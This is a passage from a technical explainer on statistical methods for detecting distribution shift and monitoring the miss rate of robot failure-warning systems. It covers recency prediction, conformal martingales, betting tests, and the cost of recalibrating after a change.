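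So the flaw in the proof probably did little harm in the aircraft experiments, but the 1% limit doesn't cover the free-flying robot. A simple fix is to discard each held-back input after use, but that requires holding back as many inputs as there will be runs to monitor.

### An aircraft at dusk

The main experiments used a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line, much like the one used to test the fallback controller. Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 taxiing runs between 8am and 10pm. The 639 runs before 5pm served as the original data, and the evening runs arrived in time order. They compared recency prediction with two conformal test martingales, an older kind of change detector. One measured how far each new image was from the nearest old one, and the other did the same with features from a pretrained neural network. All three methods had an alarm threshold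 of 100.

| 100 trials | Recency prediction | Conformal, raw images | Conformal, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of runs before the alarm | 14.45 | 161.18 | 37.44 |
| Average time of the alarm | 5:12pm | 7:25pm | 5:30pm |
| Trials without an alarm | 0 | 34 | 1 |

From about 6:20pm, a vision-based controller trained on morning images consistently failed to keep the aircraft on the runway. Recency prediction gave 68 minutes' warning on average, and the raw-image detector was 65 minutes late. The monitored images came from an aircraft that steered by its true position, so the detectors could not rely on images of it leaving the runway.

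An average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network made less than one mistake per trial on average. Its original training probably helped, because it had learned to tell later images from earlier ones in data running from morning to afternoon, and the fading evening light continues the same trend. The detector would also have raised this alarm on any ordinary evening. That is useful when the controller has seen only mornings, but a team that wants alarms only on unusual evenings would have to include ordinary ones in the original data.

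In another test, a camera was knocked slightly out of position. Recency prediction detected the change in all 100 trials, after 21.8 runs on average, and raised no alarm in 100 trials with the camera in place. But the same controller consistently failed with the tilted camera. A single aircraft would have gone through about twenty bad runs before the alarm, so this test doesn't fit Luo and colleagues' general statement that their method detected changes before a failure in all their experiments. They also say the method is less useful for abrupt changes like this one.

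In 300 trials with no change, recency prediction raised two false alarms, after 44 and 57 runs. The two conformal detectors raised two and one. Two in 300 is 0.67%, which is within the limit, but 300 trials are too few to confirm that the true rate is also within it. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 2.4%, which includes the 2% that reuse might cause.

### A docking target losing its paint

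Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table, as a stand-in for a spacecraft. The robot used a camera to steer towards a docking target. After 30 normal runs, they added a white strip across the target after every run to simulate paint chipping off with each docking. Recency prediction raised the alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to reach its position at run 30. Neither conformal detector raised an alarm before the failure.

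An alarm at exactly run 21 means 18 right guesses and 3 wrong ones. This was a single sequence of runs with about ten held-back images, so it shows that the method can work on real hardware but gives little evidence of how reliably. The early alarm is still impressive, because the robot was completing its task until run 30 and a monitor that counted failures would have found none before then.

### When the difference is hard to see

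Luo and colleagues also compared the three detectors on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, altering the new images in 15 ways, such as adding fog, blur or noise. Recency prediction was the fastest for 13 alterations of CIFAR-100 and 9 of CIFAR-10, and it detected every alteration in every trial. On a simpler task, telling red wines from white by 11 chemical measurements, it took 16.4 samples and the conformal detector took 22.1, a much smaller advantage than with images.

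It did worst with JPEG compression, which leaves only faint traces in images of 32 by 32 pixels. It needed 313 images on CIFAR-100 and 316 on CIFAR-10, while the conformal detector with learned features needed 117 and 36. The conformal detector that used raw images missed this change in almost every trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a slight change may also leave more time before anything goes wrong. That is plausible for compression but not guaranteed, because a controller can depend on the detail that compression removes.

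The 62% limit may partly explain the delay. M keeps shrinking while the network is right only 55% or 60% of the time, so once the network has improved, M first has to grow back to its earlier value.

### Conformal test martingales

The two baselines come from a method that Vovk and others introduced in 2003. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews it and notes that all methods then known for testing exchangeability online were of this kind. It turns each new input into a rank:

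1. Compute a score for the new input, for example its distance to the nearest training input.
2. Turn the score into a p-value by dividing its rank among all the scores so far by their number.
3. Bet against the p-values being evenly spread, and multiply the running total by the result.

If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. Recency prediction lacks this property when it reuses inputs. Although a conformal detector compares each new score with all the old ones, the earlier ranks don't help predict the next one.

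In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use a betting method called the Simple Jumper. It divides its capital between a bet on low p-values, a bet on high ones and no bet, and moves a little capital between the three at every step. With a p-value of p, the two bets multiply their capital by 1.5 − p and 0.5 + p respectively. In one test, a model trained on white wines began to receive red ones, and the total capital climbed to about 10⁷⁰. The median delay at a threshold of 100 depended heavily on the score. It was 29 wines for the distance to the nearest training wine, 55 for the signed prediction error of a neural network, and 720 for the size of another model's error.

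The choice of score also determines which changes a detector can pick up. A score based on prediction errors misses changes that don't affect the errors, which Vovk and colleagues consider sensible when the detector is used only to decide whether to retrain the model. Computing such a score also requires the right answers, which a robot seldom has while working. The Simple Jumper detects only shifts in the average p-value, so *Betting on Moments* (2026) adds bets on the spread of the p-values and on finer features of their distribution. But no bet on the p-values can detect a change that leaves them uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change can do this, and even when the score is built with full knowledge of the original distribution.

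Recency prediction learns how to compare inputs instead of relying on a score chosen beforehand. This is the most likely reason for its speed on images, where the distance between two sets of pixels is a poor measure of what has changed. It misses any change that its network can't learn.

### A change that comes late

In all of these experiments with recency prediction, the change began with the first new run. A robot in service may work normally for months before a change, and M shrinks during that time. With fair coin flips, the logarithm of M falls by 0.12 per run on average, so after 1,000 unchanged runs M is typically around 10⁻⁵². Even if every guess from then on were right, the alarm would take about 330 runs to go off instead of 13.

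Conformal test martingales have the same problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the time before it. Vovk and colleagues had proposed two remedies from classical quality control. The simpler one, CUSUM, raises the alarm when the total reaches 100 times its lowest earlier value, so past losses no longer delay the alarm. With this rule, recency prediction could again react in 13 runs.

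The drawback is a weaker guarantee. CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and only the average wait for it is guaranteed to be at least 100 runs. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 runs requires a factor of 10,000, and the fastest possible alarm then takes 25 correct guesses.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas keep the original guarantee with a detector that starts a new martingale at every step, gives each one a share of the initial capital, and adds up the results. The shares must sum to at most 1. If the martingale that starts at run k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), the one that starts right after 1,000 unchanged runs gets about a millionth of the capital. It then has to grow by a factor of 100 million, which takes 49 right guesses, more than CUSUM needs but far fewer than 330. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 1%. With suitable shares, the delay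 grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that for late changes no method with this guarantee can do essentially better. They worked with conformal p-values, but the argument for the guarantee also applies to recency prediction with fresh held-back inputs.

Late detection has another difficulty, which affects only the conformal method. After a change, the new scores join the pool used for ranking, so later ones look more and more normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. In some of the wine tests, the total stopped growing because red wine had come to look normal. Recency prediction avoids this because new inputs never enter the held-back set. But a fixed set of old inputs brings back the problem of reuse. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes recent detectors that reuse the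 set anyway and subtract a penalty for how poorly a limited set represents the old conditions. These detectors would suit a team that can't hold back a fresh input for every run.

### Adjusting the bet

Statisticians were using classifiers to compare two samples before recency prediction. If a classifier does better than chance on data it hasn't seen, the samples come from different distributions. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) traces this use of classifier scores to a 2004 report by Jerome Friedman. Most later tests needed a sample size fixed in advance. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) gave a general recipe for tests that can stop at any time. Such a test bets on each new observation so that, if the samples have the same distribution, the expected gain is zero given everything seen so far.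 Lemma 2 is missing the condition "given everything seen so far".

Recency prediction always stakes 46% of M. M grows fastest when the stake is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the network is right. A 46% stake is therefore ideal for a network that is right 73% of the time, but the ideal stake for one that is right 60% of the time is 20%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas don't assume that p is known. Before each guess, a learning rule called the online Newton step uses the results so far to set the stake between 0 and 50%. The stake rises when the classifier does well and falls towards zero when it doesn't. Each bet remains fair because the rule uses only past results. The table shows roughly how many runs it takes for M to reach 100 if the network's accuracy stays constant. The last column uses the best stake up to 50% from the start, whereas the learning rule approaches it gradually.

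| Share of right guesses | Fixed stake of 46% | Best stake up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | M tends to shrink | 920 |
| 60% | M tends to shrink | 230 |
| 65% | 154 | 101 |
| 70% | 58 | 56 |
| 80% | 26 | 25 |

For an accurate network the fixed stake is almost as good, so changing it wouldn't have sped up the alarm at dusk. Changing it helps the less accurate networks at the top of the table. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that their test eventually raises the alarm with probability 1 if the classifier is better than chance on average in the long run, which removes the 62% limit. They also describe a version that stakes more when the classifier is more confident. In an experiment with photographs of faces, where the two samples showed different emotions, this approach needed fewer images than a standard test based on a fixed measure of similarity.

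A low stake in quiet times also protects M from the steady losses described above. But the learning rule is designed to do as well as the best *constant* stake over the whole record, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* calls this a poor target when the change comes late, because the best stake is zero before the change and may be large afterwards.

In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) found a related weakness. A classifier that keeps learning is better now than its past average, so a stake based on that average is too low. They leave out each past observation in turn, work out how well a predictor trained on the rest would have done on it, and set the stake from the average result. They also keep the stake low while the uncertainty is large, because early estimates are noisy. In their experiments, which used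 fixed measures of similarity instead of neural networks, this gave more powerful tests than earlier ways of betting. In *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) train a neural network directly to make the total grow as fast as possible, instead of setting a separate stake.

### How fast the evidence can grow

Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, works out the limit that all these tests are approaching. For pairs of one old and one new input, the answer depends on what counts as "no change":

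- If the test must be valid for every exchangeable pair, even one whose two inputs depend on each other, its total can at most double with each pair. An alarm at 100 then takes at least 7 pairs.
- If the two inputs are independent of each other, the total can at most quadruple, and 4 pairs can be enough.

Recency prediction needs 13, partly because it stakes less than half of M and partly because it uses only whether a guess was right. A guess made with 99% confidence counts the same as one made with 51%. In the faster test, the classifier gives each input a probability η of coming from the old conditions. The total is then multiplied by

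4 · η(old input) · (1 − η(new input)).

When η is one half for both inputs, the factor is 1 and multiplying by it has no effect. When the classifier is nearly certain and right about both, the factor is close to 4. If the inputs are independent and nothing has changed, the factor's average is 4a(1 − a), where a is the average of η, so it is at most 1. If the inputs are dependent, the factor can average 2 without any change, for example when the old input is 0 whenever the new one is 1 and vice versa, with both cases equally likely.

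For independent pairs, the fastest possible growth of the total's logarithm is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence per pair. The divergence measures how different two distributions are, from zero if they are identical to ln 2, about 0.69, if they don't overlap. Ramdas constructs a single test that reaches this growth rate in the long run for any two distributions, without knowing either of them. A test with an imperfect classifier falls short of the rate by exactly the classifier's excess logarithmic loss, a standard measure of how good its predicted probabilities are. An engineer can therefore reduce the shortfall by training the classifier to minimize logarithmic loss.

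An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose each image is summarized by its brightness, which is normally distributed, and a change lowers the average by one standard deviation. With the best possible classifier, known from the start, M or its counterpart would reach 100 after about this many new runs:

| Test | Growth of the logarithm per new run | Runs to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction, fixed stake | 0.14 | 33 |
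| Best test for exchangeable pairs | 0.20 | 23 |
| Best test for independent pairs | 0.22 | 21 |
| Best test with unlimited old inputs | 0.50 | 9 |

Better betting cuts the number of runs needed by about a third. Using more old inputs cuts it much more, because pairing each new image with a single old one discards most of what a team knows about the old conditions. Ramdas extends his test to samples of unequal size, which suits robotics, where teams often have thousands of old runs and only a few new ones.

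These rates hold in the long run, and a real classifier first has to learn the difference. In some of the experiments Ramdas reports, an older test with a fixed measure of similarity raised the alarm sooner. His practical version for images follows the same order as recency prediction. It scores each pair with the current classifier, records the result, and only then trains on the pair. An engineer can change anything about the network between pairs, including its architecture, without affecting the limit on false alarms.

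## Measuring misses in service and restoring the guarantee

By comparing recent inputs with older ones, a team can learn that a robot's surroundings look different, but not whether its warning system still catches failures. (From here on, an *alert* comes from a detector or monitor that checks the warning system, and an *alarm* from the warning system itself.)

If someone repaints a grey warehouse wall yellow, the recency detector may raise an alert after 13 runs, even though the robot still hits shelves in the same situations and the miss rate has not changed.

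Worn brakes can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 runs end in a collision and the warning system misses 5 of them. As the brakes wear, another 50 runs end in a collision because the robot no longer stops in time. The forecaster was trained on data from a robot with good brakes and still predicts a comfortable gap, so the system misses 40 of these. The miss rate rises from 5% to 30% (45 of 150). But the camera images up to the moment of braking look the same as before, so a detector that uses them is unlikely to detect the change.

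Even when a change is visible, its appearance doesn't reliably show how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag, or moved to one side. Only moving the digits consistently caused many more errors, although to a person this is arguably the mildest of the three changes. In a second test, they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

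### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore ignore the inputs and look for an increase in errors:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's error rate from held-out cases.
2. In service, update a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since deployment whenever new outcomes arrive.
3. Raise an alert when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance, for example 5 percentage points.

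The lower limit has to hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary confidence limit holds for one sample size chosen in advance, so if a team checks it after every case, it will fail by chance far more often than intended. With a limit that holds at all times, the probability of ever raising a false alert is at most a chosen δ, even if conditions keep changing.

The average since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. If a warning system has missed 5% of its first 1,000 failures and then starts to miss 20%, it takes another 500 failures for the average to pass 10%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead. Their statistic is another running total of bets:

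M = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)).

To monitor a miss rate, a team would count each failure as one step. zᵢ is 1 if failure i went unflagged and 0 if the alarm flagged it. ε is the highest acceptable miss rate. The stake λᵢ lies between 0 and 1/ε and may depend only on earlier results. With ε = 5% and a stake of 5, each miss multiplies M by 5.75 and each flagged failure multiplies it by 0.75. The monitor raises an alert when M reaches 1/δ.

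If the chance of a miss, given everything that came before, never exceeds ε, then M has no upward drift and reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This holds for any kind of shift and doesn't require independent cases. But the method assumes the true outcome becomes known after every decision.

The next table shows how long such a monitor would take if it tested for a miss rate above 5%, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alert. The times are calculated for the best constant stake in each case and a robot that fails in 1% of runs.

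| Miss rate after the change | Failures before the alert | Runs before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 220 | about 22,000 |
| 20% | about 33 | about 3,300 |
| 30% | about 14 | about 1,400 |
| 50% | about 6 | about 600 |

The monitor can also raise an alert when nothing has changed, because 38% of alarms calibrated on 19 failures have a true miss rate above 5% from the start. Such an alert would be correct about the miss rate, but it wouldn't be evidence of a shift. To detect only changes, the team could test for a higher miss rate, such as 10%, or calibrate on at least 59 failures.

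Timans and colleagues tried their monitor on about 12,000 recordings of a naval gas turbine whose compressor slowly wears out. A model trained on the early, healthy period predicted a range for the compressor's condition, and a prediction counted as an error if the true value fell outside that range. They tested for an error rate above 10% and allowed a 10% chance of a false alert. They repeated the test 50 times for many widths of the range.

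When the monitor emphasized the 50 most recent steps, it alerted an average of 394 steps after the true error rate passed 10%, and it raised no false alerts. A simple average of recent errors took only 146 steps, but it raised false alerts for more than half of the widths, and for 9% of them it did so in more than 10% of trials. An older betting method took 1,077 steps.

Without the 50-step window, the new monitor took 1,416 steps, so most of its speed came from discounting the healthy period. The guarantee still holds if the window only limits which data are used to set the stake. If the monitor also drops old factors from M, the chance of a false alert grows over time, and the bound no longer covers the whole deployment.

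These recordings include the compressor's true condition at every step, which an engineer on a ship could learn only by inspecting the compressor.

Monitoring errors also can't give warning before they occur. Luo and colleagues raise this objection in their work on recency prediction, using the example of a bolt that slowly loosens without affecting performance until it falls out. They add that well-designed systems compensate for many errors, which can stay hidden until there are too many to compensate for. This is a good reason to also run an input detector and treat its alerts as prompts to inspect the robot.

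### Failures that an intervention hides

Monitoring the miss rate requires counting every failure, including those the alarm flagged. But if a robot stops whenever the alarm goes off, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs would fail without intervention. The alarm goes off in 95 of these and in 990 of the 9,900 safe runs, and the robot stops each time. The team sees 5 unflagged failures and 1,085 alarms, but can't tell how many of the alarms were real. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% (if all were real) to 100% (if none were).

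This problem is well known in medicine. If doctors treat the patients a model flags as high risk, fewer of them fall ill, and the model's correct warnings look like mistakes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that this makes the share of correct warnings look lower than it is. They trace the problem to diagnostic testing, where a test result often determines whether a patient has the biopsy that would show whether the result was right.

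Untreated patients alone are not a representative sample, because most of them had a low predicted risk. A common correction gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, consider this fragile because the weights depend on how often doctors follow the model, which changes with their trust in it. The correction is impossible for a robot that stops at every alarm, because no flagged run continues.

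They show that untreated patients are enough for a different purpose, which is to detect a change in how often patients with a given predicted risk fall ill. This works under either of two assumptions:

- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
- The decision is related to it, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

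The first assumption fails if an operator watches the robot and steps in when an alarm looks serious. The second might hold for a while, but probably not after repeated false alarms have made the operator less willing to step in. Even if one of these assumptions holds, the team learns nothing about scores at which someone always intervenes.

A team can still measure how many runs end in an unflagged failure, because interventions don't hide these failures. If 1% of runs fail and the target miss rate is 5%, such runs should make up at most 0.05% of the total, according to the bound Feldman and colleagues derived for whole runs. The statistic from Timans and colleagues can test this limit, treating each run as one step. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the test raises an alert after about 1,600 runs, compared with 1,400 if the team could see every outcome.

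So hidden outcomes delay the alert only a little, provided the failure rate stays at 1%. If failures become twice as common, unflagged failures do too, even though the miss rate is unchanged. If failures become rarer, a higher miss rate can go unnoticed. This may be acceptable to a team that mainly wants to limit accidents, because those accidents are the unflagged failures.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

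To measure the miss rate, a team has to find out what would have happened after at least some alarms. One way is to ignore a random 10% of alarms and multiply the number of failures that follow by ten. In the example, about 108 flagged runs would continue and 9 or 10 of them would fail, giving an estimate of about 95 real alarms, typically off by about 30. But the robot would have 14 or 15 actual failures instead of 5, which may be reasonable for a robot arm that sometimes drops a parcel, but not for an aircraft.

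The calculation assumes that the operator ignores alarms at random, with a known probability above zero. If the operator ignores only the alarms that look harmless, the estimate of real alarms will be too low and the miss rate will look too high.

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) use the same weighting in a form of adaptive calibration for robots that learn from a person who only sometimes corrects them. When the robot sees the correct action, it adjusts its margin of uncertainty by the usual amount divided by the probability of seeing it. The long-run error rate then approaches its target, although the proof holds only on average over which outcomes the robot happens to see. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots operate for a limited time, over which a long-run guarantee ensures little. When they tested the method on share prices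 and revealed only 10% of the outcomes, large adjustments made the margins much wider than necessary.

The team can check an alarm without risking a real accident by starting a simulator from the state in which the alarm went off and letting the run continue without intervention. This assumes that the simulated robot fails when the real one would, which is doubtful after an unknown change. For example, if the real robot would fail because its brakes have worn, a simulated robot with good brakes will stop in time and make a correct alarm look false.

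A person can also review recordings of flagged runs and judge which were heading for failure. This adds the assumption that the reviewer's judgement is accurate and stays consistent, and even an experienced reviewer can't see worn brakes in a video. For their alarm, Feldman and colleagues define a failure as a run that an observer would stop, so a reviewer can recognize one without a simulator. But if the alarm interrupts a run before the observer would have stopped it, the reviewer still has to guess how it would have continued.

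A few real outcomes can correct errors in simulated or reviewed ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models with many machine-made labels and few true ones. The method calculates the error rate from the machine-made labels, then adds the average difference between true and machine-made results for cases that have both. The estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the machine-made labels are, so the limit on false alerts still holds.

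They tested this on an image classifier by gradually adding noise to the images, with one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each step. The classifier's error rate passed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alert at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels raised no alert during the test. In another test, they monitored a language model that answered questions. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alert came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

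The gain in speed is modest, but the method would let a robotics team use a simulator without assuming it is accurate. The true outcomes would have to come from a random sample of the flagged runs, so the team would still need to let the robot continue after some alarms.

### What recalibration costs

Once the miss rate is too high, the team can restore the guarantee by repeating the calibration with failures from the new conditions. If 1% of runs fail, collecting the 19 failures needed for a marginal 5% guarantee takes about 1,900 runs. A robot that completes 20 runs a day would need more than three months, while a fleet of 100 such robots would need about a day. Even if an input detector raises an alert after 13 runs, the team will not know the miss rate for nearly 1,900 more. If the miss rate has risen to 30%, the team should expect about six unflagged failures in that time.

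These figures assume the robot no longer stops when the alarm goes off, so the team can record every failure. If the robot still stops, the team can record only unflagged failures. These all score above the old threshold, so they are a biased sample, but the team can still use them. Suppose the team collects 19 unflagged failures and raises the threshold to the highest of their scores. Every failure the old alarm caught still sets off the new one, and by the equal-ranks argument the new alarm misses, on average, one in 20 of the failures the old alarm missed. The new miss rate is therefore at most 5%, whatever the old one was.

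If the team knows that the old alarm misses at most 30% of failures, the team only has to catch five out of six of those misses, and 5 unflagged failures are enough for that. The table assumes that 1% of runs fail and that the old alarm misses 30% of these failures.

| Failures collected | Guarantee | Number needed | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 5% on average | 19 | 1,900 |
| All failures | 5% with 95% confidence | 59 | 5,900 |
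| Unflagged failures only | 5% on average | 19 | 6,300 |
| Unflagged failures only, old miss rate known to be at most 30% | 5% on average | 5 | 1,700 |

The last two rows raise more false alarms than necessary, because the threshold depends only on the failures with the most misleading scores.

All four rows assume that conditions stay the same while the team collects failures. If the brakes keep wearing during those runs, the first failures will be out of date by the time the last one occurs. The new set should also leave out failures from before the alert, because some of them come from the old conditions and those that triggered an error monitor are likely to include unusually many misses.

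### Between the alert and the new threshold

The simplest immediate precaution is to raise the alarm threshold. This can't increase the miss rate, because every situation that set off the alarm before still does. But it provides a new bound on that rate only if the team can limit the size of the shift.

In the earlier example of driving on ice, where forecasts became 5 metres too optimistic, raising the threshold by 5 metres would bring the miss rate back from 26% to 5% and return the false-alarm rate to 9%. If the forecasts were 10 metres too optimistic, the miss rate would still be 26% with the higher threshold. Adaptive calibration doesn't require an estimate of the shift, but it adjusts only after errors have occurred. Only a threshold that always raises the alarm is safe against every shift, and using it would in practice mean taking the robot out of service.

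Restricting where or how the robot operates can reduce the number of accidents. For example, a warehouse robot with worn brakes would probably collide less often if it drove at half speed. But its remaining collisions would differ from the recorded ones, so the bound on the miss rate wouldn't apply to them.

Returning the robot to conditions covered by the recordings is better for the guarantee. For example, a team might run a robot only by day if it has trouble at night. If half of its recorded failures happened by day, the old alarm misses at most 10% of daytime failures on average. With at least 19 recorded daytime failures, the team can recalibrate on those alone and lower that limit to 5% without new recordings.

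The team can also produce new failures in a simulator, where they do no damage. At a failure rate of 1%, the team still needs about 1,900 runs, but a computer can do many of them in parallel. Feldman and colleagues advise drawing the starting states from those expected in service, so that the simulated failures resemble real ones. The simulator must also include whatever has changed, such as worn brakes, so someone has to find and measure the change first.

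The resulting guarantee covers simulated failures. For real failures, the limit on the miss rate rises by the total variation distance between the simulated and real failure distributions. The team can't measure this distance without real failures, but even a few are a useful check. If the miss rate were 5%, two or more of the first five failures would go unflagged only about 2% of the time, so that result would be a strong reason to doubt the simulator.
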